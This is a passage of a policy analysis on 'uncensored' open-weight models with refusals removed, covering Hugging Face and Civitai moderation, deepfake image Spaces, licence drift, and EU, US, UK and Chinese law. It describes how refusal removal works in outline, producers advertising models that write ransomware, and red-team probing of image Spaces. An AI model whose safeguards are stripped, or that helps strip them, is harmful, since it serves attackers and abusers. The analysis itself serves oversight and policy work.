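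Hugging Face built the policy around consent, so it fits some kinds of harm better than others. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company explained that it wanted to address consent to what users see and to how people's identities are represented. A model for making sexual images of a particular actress has an identifiable victim who has not consented. Heron-8B-Uncensored has no particular victim when the producer uploads it, and most of what people later ask it may be harmless.

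### Designed for harm, or willing to help with it

A moderator can usually judge a photograph by looking at it. A model is partly content and partly an open-ended tool, and most of the harm depends on what somebody later asks it to do. Three invented repositories show how little the word "designed" settles:

- Heron-8B-Uncensored has a card that says only that the model no longer refuses.
- Heron-8B-Offensive-Cyber contains exactly the same weights, but its card recommends it for breaking into networks.
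- Kestrel-8B is a fine-tune of Heron-8B-Uncensored that somebody trained on malicious code and uploaded with an empty card.

The policy most clearly covers Heron-8B-Offensive-Cyber, which is no more dangerous than Heron-8B-Uncensored. Kestrel-8B is the only model anyone trained for harm, but nothing in its repository shows this. The ban on content that "attempts to" generate malicious code doesn't help much either. It covers a great many ordinary coding models if it means any model that will write malware on request, but almost none if the model has to do so unprompted.

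Lineage could help a moderator find Kestrel-8B. Removing refusals mainly makes a model more willing to attempt harmful tasks, while training on malicious code should make it more skilled at them. The hub could run Kestrel-8B and its uncensored parent on the same 100 hacking tasks. Both would try every task, so a difference in scores would reflect skill. If the parent solved 10 and Kestrel-8B solved 35, somebody had almost certainly trained Kestrel-8B to hack. Without the parent's score, a 35 could just mean that Heron was already a good coding model.

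GitHub applies a similar purpose test but explains more about how it decides. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bars projects that are designed for, promote or suggest using AI to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or intimate images of people without their consent. GitHub judges a project in context, including how its owner has configured and marketed it. This would cover a tool marketed for one of those purposes, but probably not a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't refuse requests.

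Hacking isn't on that list, and GitHub's rules for it are more permissive. Under *Active Malware or Exploits*, GitHub allows dual-use material (useful for both attack and defence) and assumes that people who post security research mean well. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict a particular item to interrupt an attack in progress. Hugging Face's security clause makes no such allowance for research, so its rule is stricter as written. A hub that adopted GitHub's approach would have to wait for evidence of an attack before restricting a model, and that evidence may never appear if people run the model on private machines.

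### The October 2026 removal

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The altered version's name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker reported in November that the producer of that version still had several other models on the site, marketed as "unrestricted" or as altered to stop refusing. One was another version of GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. The producer claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

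Other accounts had models with equally explicit descriptions. One marketed a version of DeepSeek-4.1 for cybersecurity. Another described its derivative of GLM-5.3 as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed that in tests it had produced working keyloggers, ransomware and password-guessing tools. It is hard to see how the policy could forbid the removed model but allow the GLM-5.3 derivative.

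Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others. The simplest explanation is that somebody reported the removed model. In July 2025, the company said it relied on reports when it was asked about models for making pornography of celebrities by Transformer, the publication Stokel-Walker writes for. Reports can't be the whole explanation, because Hugging Face then removed only some of the models that Transformer had reported to it (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). Staff may have judged each file separately, or may not have finished.

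Nobody has published a comparison of the two altered versions of GLM-5.3 from the same producer, so it is unclear whether they had the same weights. If they did, the model stayed available on Hugging Face after the hub removed one of its names. Removing the name still has some value, since advertising break-in tools on a hub makes them easier to find and seem more acceptable. But it also encourages producers to choose blander names. Trackers find uncensored models mostly through their names and cards, so a hub that penalizes only frank descriptions will make its own record less informative.

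Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions had been removed. The producer of an uncensored version removes the model's refusals but does not add the hacking skill, which comes from the original developer. A hub that removed every uncensored version would still host the original, which anyone could alter again.

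### Who applies the warning label

Lin and colleagues found that 16.52% of the models they classed as uncensored (about 1,900 of 11,598) carried Hugging Face's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label. The uploader usually applies this label, so the figure doesn't measure the share of models that Hugging Face has moderated. According to Hugging Face, anyone can propose adding the label to a model card as a tag, and the repository's authors decide whether to accept the change.

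The low share doesn't show that uploaders are hiding anything. Hugging Face created the label to spare visitors violent and sexual content they hadn't asked for, so it suits an erotic role-play model better than one altered to answer questions about hacking. Lin and colleagues also counted unaltered originals that had no safeguards, and the developers of those models had little reason to use the label. The share among deliberately altered models is probably higher than 16.52%, though still a minority unless the originals make up most of the total.

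The label has a mild effect. Visitors see a pop-up warning, which they can click through to reach the repository or turn off in their settings. A program that downloads the weights directly presumably never shows the warning.

A separate "refusals removed" label would be more useful. The hub could copy it automatically from an uncensored model to its quantized copies, and ask the owners of merges and fine-tunes whether it still applied. A company choosing a model for a customer service chatbot would then know that the model's refusals had been removed, even if a redistributor had dropped the word "uncensored" from the name. Uploaders would have little reason to avoid the label as long as it carried no penalty. If the hub hid labelled models from search results, many producers would stop using the label. A hub that wants to restrict models should therefore choose them by testing and use the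 label only to inform users.

Download conditions set by the uploader have a similar weakness. They require a login, which discourages casual users and records which accounts requested the model. But the person who removed the model's refusals also decides who may have it. The restriction would be stronger if the hub set the same conditions on every known copy.

### Sexual deepfakes

Hubs have more experience with image models that generate fake nude or pornographic images of real people. The rules for these models are clearer, but enforcement has been patchy. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analysed the metadata of thousands of downloadable image-model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai. It found variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people on both sites, although the sites' terms prohibited such uses.

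In July 2026, AI Forensics examined Spaces, the browser applications that Hugging Face hosts. It gave each model behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces a single short prompt to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so. It also used a language model to read the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output at all, and none checked what users submitted.

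To see what people ask for, AI Forensics ran its own image-editing Spaces for a week, which returned an error instead of an image every time. It collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and 73% of them were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% (about 53 requests) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person, so a filter for celebrities' names would have stopped very few.

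AI Forensics calls the 73% a lower bound because it hadn't marketed its Spaces as sexual, but it may not be one. People who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again, which would inflate the count, and people with innocent requests have many other photo editors to choose from. The figure is good evidence of heavy misuse on a few Spaces but weak evidence about the other 1.5 million.

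Officials reacted within days. France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service for illegal content and France's media regulator, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). In the United States, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive on July 30 to ask what review a Space undergoes before it goes public, how many Spaces the company has removed and how a victim should report one (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

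The letter also cites press reports that Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. A week later, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests Spaces to identify those that can produce such images. Hugging Face's claim is compatible with the prototype. Inspecting every request to 1.5 million applications, each with its own code, would be very difficult, but sending each application a few test requests when its owner publishes or changes it is much easier and would be enough to find most of the Spaces that AI Forensics complained about.

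The same approach would work for Spaces that offer uncensored chatbots. Hugging Face runs these Spaces, so disabling one stops everyone from using that installation, whereas people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep running them. A hub that wants quick results should start with the applications it runs on its own machines.

### What happened when Civitai changed its rules

Pressure from payment processors led Civitai, the hub for image models, to announce in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people. It gave the original uploaders a short time before removing the models, and users organised to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

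The ban may still reduce use of these models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* and 10a Labs both found text models concentrated in a few places, and the same is true of video. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate amount of sexual AI video to a small number of models, including Wan 2.x, whose variants people get largely from a few sites such as Civitai. People who know about a model can still get it after it moves to a folder on another hub, but those who found models by browsing Civitai may not find it there. No published count compares downloads before and after the move.

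Hubs could also make such a move harder. Civitai could have given Hugging Face a list of hashes of the banned files, and Hugging Face could have compared new uploads with it. People archiving files usually leave them unchanged, so the hashes would have matched. A hash list would work less well for language models, because redistributors keep making new quantized copies with different hashes.

### The argument over hosting

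Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that uncensored models on a public hub are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees distributing the result on a mass scale as different. Catherine Flick, a professor who works on the ethics of technology, goes further. She thinks the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release, according to a Taiwanese summary of the story, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026).

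The developer of a popular uncensoring tool replies that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". The developer calls the refusals "censorship" and says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Woodward partly agrees that there are legitimate uses, since security professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate vulnerabilities. But the developer has an interest in the claim about demand and gives no figures to support it. The experiment by AI Forensics is a reason for caution, because people used a general-purpose tool very differently from the innocent ways its description suggested. That experiment studied image editing, though, and most requests to an uncensored text model could still be harmless.

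Much of the disagreement depends on how many people would misuse an uncensored model from a hub but would not, or could not, make one themselves. That group may be shrinking for small models, since automated tools have made them easy enough to uncensor that hundreds of new producers now do it. It is probably larger for models like GLM-5.3, which require more expensive hardware to uncensor and are more useful for hacking. A hub with limited staff should therefore focus on the most capable models rather than the thousands of small ones that make up most of the census.

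Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish the science behind a common way of removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". According to 何, Arditi would like researchers to look for a middle course between models that developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions. A hospital or security company could then adapt a model to its work without removing all the safeguards.

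A hub could favour partly adapted models in search, such as a security model that discusses malware in detail but still refuses to help with a nerve agent. This is an attractive idea, but a hub can't carry it out alone. It would have to test each type of request separately, because a single compliance score would give that model a similar middling score to one that complies with all types of request, but unreliably. Users could also still remove the remaining refusals.

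On the present evidence, removal is easiest to justify when an uploader advertises a forbidden use or has trained a model for one. For an ordinary uncensored model, a label on every copy gives users useful information and does little to hinder legitimate work. Conditions on downloading make sense for the few models capable enough to give serious help with an attack, provided the hub applies them to the quantized copies too.

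### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face may soon have a new owner making these decisions. On September 3, 2026, Huang announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, but gave no closing date. Stokel-Walker wrote in November of a "purchase by Nvidia", but the phrase links to the same announcement, so it isn't evidence that the sale has closed.

Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to the whole AI industry and continue to support open-weight models from every developer. The announcement lists safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia could help improve, but it makes no commitment on moderation or altered models. The promise to support every developer could cover the producers of uncensored models, or only the companies whose models they alter.

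Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep Hugging Face busy, since it sells the chips people use to run open-weight models and is the largest contributor of models and data to the hub. It also has more to lose than a start-up if a senator or regulator objects to what the hub hosts, and far more money to spend on moderators and testing.

There is no sign yet that the agreement has changed moderation. The policy ConductAtlas captured seven weeks after the announcement was still the April 2025 version. Hugging Face removed the hacking model about a month after the announcement, but nothing connects the two, and it had made similarly partial removals in 2025. A written reason for each removal, or a regular count of removals under each rule, would be better evidence of a change than a single deleted model.

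## Applying licences and laws to modifiers and hubs

A hub can change its own policy at any time. Licences and laws are harder to change, but few address removing a model's refusals. Some licences forbid it, but the restriction is often missing from the record after one or two generations of derivative models. The EU imposes duties on people who modify models, but its main test for who has those duties excludes nearly every producer of uncensored models. The rules that apply to hubs mostly concern sexual images.

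### What licences allow

Apache-2.0, one of the most common licences on Hugging Face, lets anyone use, alter and share a model for any purpose. People who pass the model on must include the licence text, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. In the invented example, Heron-8B has this licence, so the producer was free to remove its refusals.

The producer may still have broken the licence by leaving out a text file. Jewitt and colleagues audited 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences (Apache-2.0, MIT or BSD-3-Clause) and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications built on models with complete notices, just 5.75% kept those notices. Anyone who drops a required notice may lose the licence's permission to copy the model, but a developer who never included the file would have little credibility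 complaining that others had left it out.

Llama and Gemma have come with stricter terms. Gemma's terms, as Laufer and colleagues quoted them in 2025, require anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to supply a copy of the agreement. They also restrict uses such as sexual chatbots.

| Licence | Does it forbid removing refusals? | What must accompany a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Apache-2.0 | No | Licence text, notices, a record of changed files |
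| OpenRAIL licences | Not in general, but they forbid certain uses | The same use restrictions |
| Gemma terms, 2025 | Probably, since Google's policy bars attempts to override safety filters | The agreement and its use restrictions |
| Llama 3.2 licence | Yes, since Meta's policy bars removing safety measures | The agreement and an attribution notice |

Gemma's entry is marked "probably" because a producer could argue that the clause covers only add-on filters, not refusals trained into the model. That argument is weaker under Meta's wording. Developers can change their terms between releases, so a tracker needs the licence for the exact version at the root of the family.

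### How restrictions disappear

Suppose another developer releases Osprey-8B under terms that forbid removing its safeguards and require every derivative to keep the same terms:

```text
developer/Osprey-8B                              license: other (restrictive terms)
└── producer/Osprey-8B-Uncensored                license: apache-2.0
    └── redistributor/Osprey-8B-Uncensored-GGUF  license: apache-2.0
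```

The producer breaks both terms and labels the result Apache-2.0, perhaps out of habit. The redistributor's script copies the label. A start-up that finds the quantized copy sees a permissive licence and has no reason to check the original terms. The label gives the start-up little legal protection, because the producer couldn't grant rights that the developer had withheld.

Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that the licence changed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. Gemma's terms most often changed to Apache-2.0 or MIT. They then arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes. The order ran mostly from restrictive licences, starting with Gemma and two Llama licences, to permissive ones, and 84% of the changes followed this order.

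The 14.98% figure is a poor estimate of how often restrictions get lost. Most declared licences are permissive, so many parents had no restrictions to lose. The figure also counts each loss only once. In the Osprey family, only the producer's link shows a change, because the quantized copy has the same licence as its parent. If redistributors made 12 copies, one link in 13 would show a change, although all 13 derivatives would have the wrong licence.

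Audits of longer chains have found more conflicts. Wang and colleagues found at least one licence conflict in 52% of the supply chains they traced from GitHub applications. This figure probably overstates the legal problems, because it includes missing licences and combinations of MIT with Apache-2.0, which developers often mix. The researchers reported 60 conflicts to the projects, and developers had confirmed 11 and fixed eight by publication. Six of the 11 confirmed conflicts involved licences written for AI, such as Llama 2's. Some of the other 49 reports may just be awaiting an answer, since half of the licence discussions about models on Hugging Face were still unresolved after two years.

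*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. Licences written for AI carried over in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. For example, of the 321 applications that used StarCoder, a code-writing model with use restrictions, and declared a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's type of licence.

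That doesn't mean the 314 developers infringed. An application that loads StarCoder from the hub doesn't redistribute the weights, and its developer can choose any licence for the application's own code. But someone who reads only the application's licence won't learn that the model it loads has restrictions.

### Who could enforce a licence

Normally only the developer can sue over a breached model licence. The developer would first have to find the producer, who may use a pseudonym and live in another country. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled, since a computer calculates them during training. Without copyright, the licence is only a contract. It would bind a producer who accepted it, but probably not someone who downloaded a redistributor's copy without agreeing to anything.

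The best-known precedents don't involve altered models. *Don't Trust the Label*, by Jewitt and colleagues, cites a 2023 Milan court ruling that breaking an open-source software licence had ended the right to distribute the software commercially, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. The Milan reasoning might help a developer sue a company that sells a product built on Osprey-8B-Uncensored. A developer who sued a hobbyist for giving the model away would face high costs and have little to recover.

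Developers may not want to sue. Alibaba advertises the number of Qwen derivatives as a sign of success, and suing hobbyists would be bad publicity. Asking a hub to take down a repository is much cheaper than suing, but the developer would need a reliable lineage record to find the copies. Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders to back up a restrictive licence with a contract or controls on who can download the model.

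### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Uploading a model to a public hub can count as placing it on the market, even if downloads are free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret these rules, including for people who modify someone else's model.

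In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats the developer who uploads a model as its provider, rather than the hub that hosts it. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

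The test is easy to apply to Heron-8B. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for every token processed. Suppose the developer trained Heron-8B on 15 trillion tokens, and the producer's alteration processed 15 million:

```text
original:    6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion  =  7.2 × 10^23 operations
threshold:   one third of the original    =  2.4 × 10^23
alteration:  6 × 8 billion × 15 million   =  7.2 × 10^17
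```

The alteration is about 333,000 times too small to pass the threshold. Because the number of weights is the same in both calculations, the producer would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as the developer used, which hardly any hobbyist could afford.

A producer who doesn't know the original model's training computation, and can't estimate it, instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10^23 operations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk.

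| Model altered | Threshold | Alteration | How far below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-8B, training computation known | 2.4 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^17 | 333,000 times |
| Heron-8B, training computation unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 7.2 × 10^17 | 46,000 times |
| Model with 400 billion weights and systemic risk, training computation unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^19 | 93,000 times |

Merging and quantizing usually involve little or no training, so most people who only merge or quantize models are even further from the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

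The Commission chose the test because it expects that much computation to change a model significantly. But a small amount can also make a large difference, as when a producer removes a model's refusals. Since the threshold is only indicative, the Commission could argue that an uncensored copy of a very capable model has a significantly different systemic risk, however little computation the alteration used.

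For now, that argument looks unlikely to succeed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and specifies the one-third test. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A hobbyist might not count as a provider even after a compute-intensive modification. Under the Act, a model reaches the market when someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge for it. A person who uploads models for fun could argue that their activity isn't commercial. That would be harder to argue for the commercial AI service that, according to the 10a Labs census, commissioned an uncensored model.

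A producer who did become a provider would have duties only for the modification. According to the guidelines, the producer would mainly have to document the change, have a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the producer would also have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

The original developer of a very capable model therefore keeps its duties when someone makes a small-scale alteration. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission moves duties to large-scale modifiers partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how they will change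 the risk. But developers can easily foresee that somebody will remove a model's refusals, so there is a good case for requiring them to plan for it.

### The exemptions for open-source models

The AI Act exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence from three duties, unless the model has systemic risk. They don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

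The licence must let anyone use, alter and share the model without payment. Apache-2.0 qualifies. The European Commission lists user thresholds among the terms that disqualify a licence, which rules out Llama licences because they require companies with a very large number of users to ask Meta for separate permission. A developer may verify users' identities before they download a model, provided the checks don't unfairly exclude people, for instance by country.

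A licence term that bans removing refusals is hard to reconcile with these rules. The guidelines require that anyone be free to alter the model without restrictions, but they also allow proportionate safety terms that limit dangerous uses. A term against using the model to attack hospitals would probably be acceptable, while one against altering its refusals might not be. The developer of a small model could therefore lose its exemption and face more paperwork by forbidding uncensored copies than by allowing them. The developer of a model with systemic risk has no exemption to lose, so the term would not add to its paperwork.

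### Europe's new rules on sexual images

Two new bans in the AI Act took effect on December 2, 2026. According to the amended law on EUR-Lex, one covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans also apply to systems already on the market, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

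The bans could affect some uncensored models. Under Recital 12, an explanatory passage reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a provider breaks the rules if it intended the system to produce the forbidden material. It also breaks them if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and it hasn't taken reasonable safety measures. The recital lists refusal training as one such measure, so a person who removes it from an image generator and offers the result as an application could violate the bans. Releasing the system as open source wouldn't exempt them, because the Act's open-source exclusion doesn't cover prohibited practices, according to Paul Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*.

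The original developer's duties are less clear. The recital expects safety measures to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". Removing refusals changes the weights, which seems significant, but it can be cheap and quick. If a court decided that this change was not significant, developers of open-weight image generators would have to anticipate it.

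The bans also apply only to AI systems, and under the Act a model normally needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. An image-editing Space would probably count as a system, but a folder of weights probably wouldn't. Neither ban covers an uncensored chatbot that helps with malware, because it doesn't produce sexual images, video or audio. Users break the rules only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material.

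A separate EU directive would reach producers and redistributors more directly. Under the text that EU governments and lawmakers agreed in June 2026, people who design AI systems to create child sexual abuse images could go to prison, according to The News' *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026). The offence also covers adapting a system for this purpose and distributing it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse*. The offence applies regardless of how much computation the adaptation took. When the deal was announced, the European Parliament and the Council still had to adopt it formally, EUbusiness reported. Directives normally take effect through national laws.

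### What the Digital Services Act requires of hosts

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to hubs as hosts of other people's content. Article 16 requires a host to let anyone report illegal content electronically and to decide on each report carefully and without delay. A host generally isn't liable for illegal content unless it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. Member states can't require a host to monitor everything. If a host removes or restricts something, even under its own policy, Article 17 requires it to tell the uploader why.

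These duties have little effect on most uncensored language models, because the models aren't illegal in themselves. Somebody can report Heron-8B-Uncensored, but the hub doesn't have to remove it. If copyright protects the weights of Osprey-8B-Uncensored, however, the developer could report that model as infringing, because the producer had no permission to distribute it.

The report would have to give the model's exact location, so the hub would learn about the producer's repository but not about quantized copies in other accounts. A hub with a good lineage record could find those copies in seconds, though the Act doesn't clearly require it to look. A developer who wants every copy removed should list each address in the report.

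### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

American federal law covers AI-generated images but hardly regulates the models that produce them. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms for user-generated content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. If a model card displayed such an image, a hub covered by the law would have to remove the image after a valid request but could keep hosting the model.

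American law also requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house when they know about it, but not to search for it. For most other content, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosts from civil suits over what users post, with exceptions including federal crimes and intellectual property. It is uncertain how far this protects a hub that distributes a harmful model, since Congress passed the law in 1996 with websites and message boards in mind.

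Britain's Online Safety Act comes closer to covering models. Services where users share content must assess the risk of illegal material and remove such material quickly once they know about it. The Act's definition of content includes "data of any description", which is broad enough to cover model weights. But content counts as illegal only if it is also connected with a crime, and possessing an uncensored chatbot is not a crime.

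The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2025, includes an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to create child sexual abuse images. The offence would make the files of some image generators illegal in themselves, so a hub could no longer treat them as neutral tools that somebody might misuse.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to anyone who offers such services to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. The rules would cover a public chatbot built on an uncensored model. It is less clear whether they cover a hub that only stores the weights, but general Chinese internet law requires network operators to stop the spread of banned information they discover.

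| Rule | Who has the duty | What a hub must know to comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Original developer, very large modifiers | Nothing about models it only hosts |
| EU bans on sexual AI systems | Providers and users of those systems | For applications it provides itself, whether they can make the forbidden material |
| Digital Services Act | Hosts | Where the reported item is and why it is illegal |
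| Take It Down Act | Platforms for user content | Which image the victim means and where identical copies are |
| Online Safety Act | Services where users share content | How likely illegal content is, and where known items are |
| China's generative AI rules | Providers of public services | For services it offers itself, what illegal output they produce |

None of these rules requires a hub to know a model's parent.

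### Who should have the duties

Lawmakers could put duties on original developers, hubs, modifiers or users.

Original developers are the easiest to identify, and they decide whether to publish the weights, the one step nobody can reverse. A law could require them to test an uncensored version of a very capable model before publishing the weights. It could also require a staged release, in which outsiders get limited access first. Developers can reasonably object that they may have no way to fix a model that fails the test. According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so technical defences can only make removing those safeguards harder.

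Developers can still leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering has substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and that one filter needed less than 1% of the training computation. However, filtering the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and knowledge of hacking is hard to separate from knowledge of computer security. For some models, a strict duty would therefore amount to a ban on releasing the weights. It would also bind only developers who need access to the country's market, so it may not cover some of the Chinese companies whose models producers often alter.

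Hubs are few and can act on thousands of repositories at once. But a hub that faces liability for every dangerous model has good reason to delete anything doubtful, including tools for security research. Uploaders can also move to another hub, perhaps in another country, as they did after Civitai's ban. A narrower duty would avoid most of the over-removal. When a hub learns that a model is illegal, the law could require it to check the model's declared quantized copies too. This would take little work, and the Take It Down Act already has a similar rule for identical images.

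It seems fair to make modifiers responsible because they remove the refusals, but a great many people modify models. Longpre and colleagues found that unaffiliated individuals accounted for 33.8% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and international or online groups for another 23.8%. A general duty to register or document changes would burden all of these people, nearly all of whom do nothing dangerous. A producer who wanted to avoid the duty could open an anonymous account from another country.

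Lowering the EU's one-third threshold would have the same problem. To cover the producer of Heron-8B-Uncensored, the Commission would have to cut it by a factor of more than 300,000, which would also cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model for a school project. An offence based on purpose, like the one in the EU's child abuse directive, is much better targeted. It would apply to a person who adapts a model to produce illegal images, but not to a novelist who wants a chatbot to write a murder scene.

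Punishing only harmful use interferes least with research and fiction, and fraud and hacking are already crimes. This approach is probably enough for most small uncensored models. It works badly when the user's machine keeps no useful record, and worst when the harm is too great to leave to a later prosecution, as with a biological attack.

Developers' duties should therefore grow with a model's capabilities, while modifiers' duties should depend on what they designed or advertised the model to do. Anonymous producers abroad would escape most of these laws, but large developers and hubs with offices, customers and bank accounts in many countries would not.
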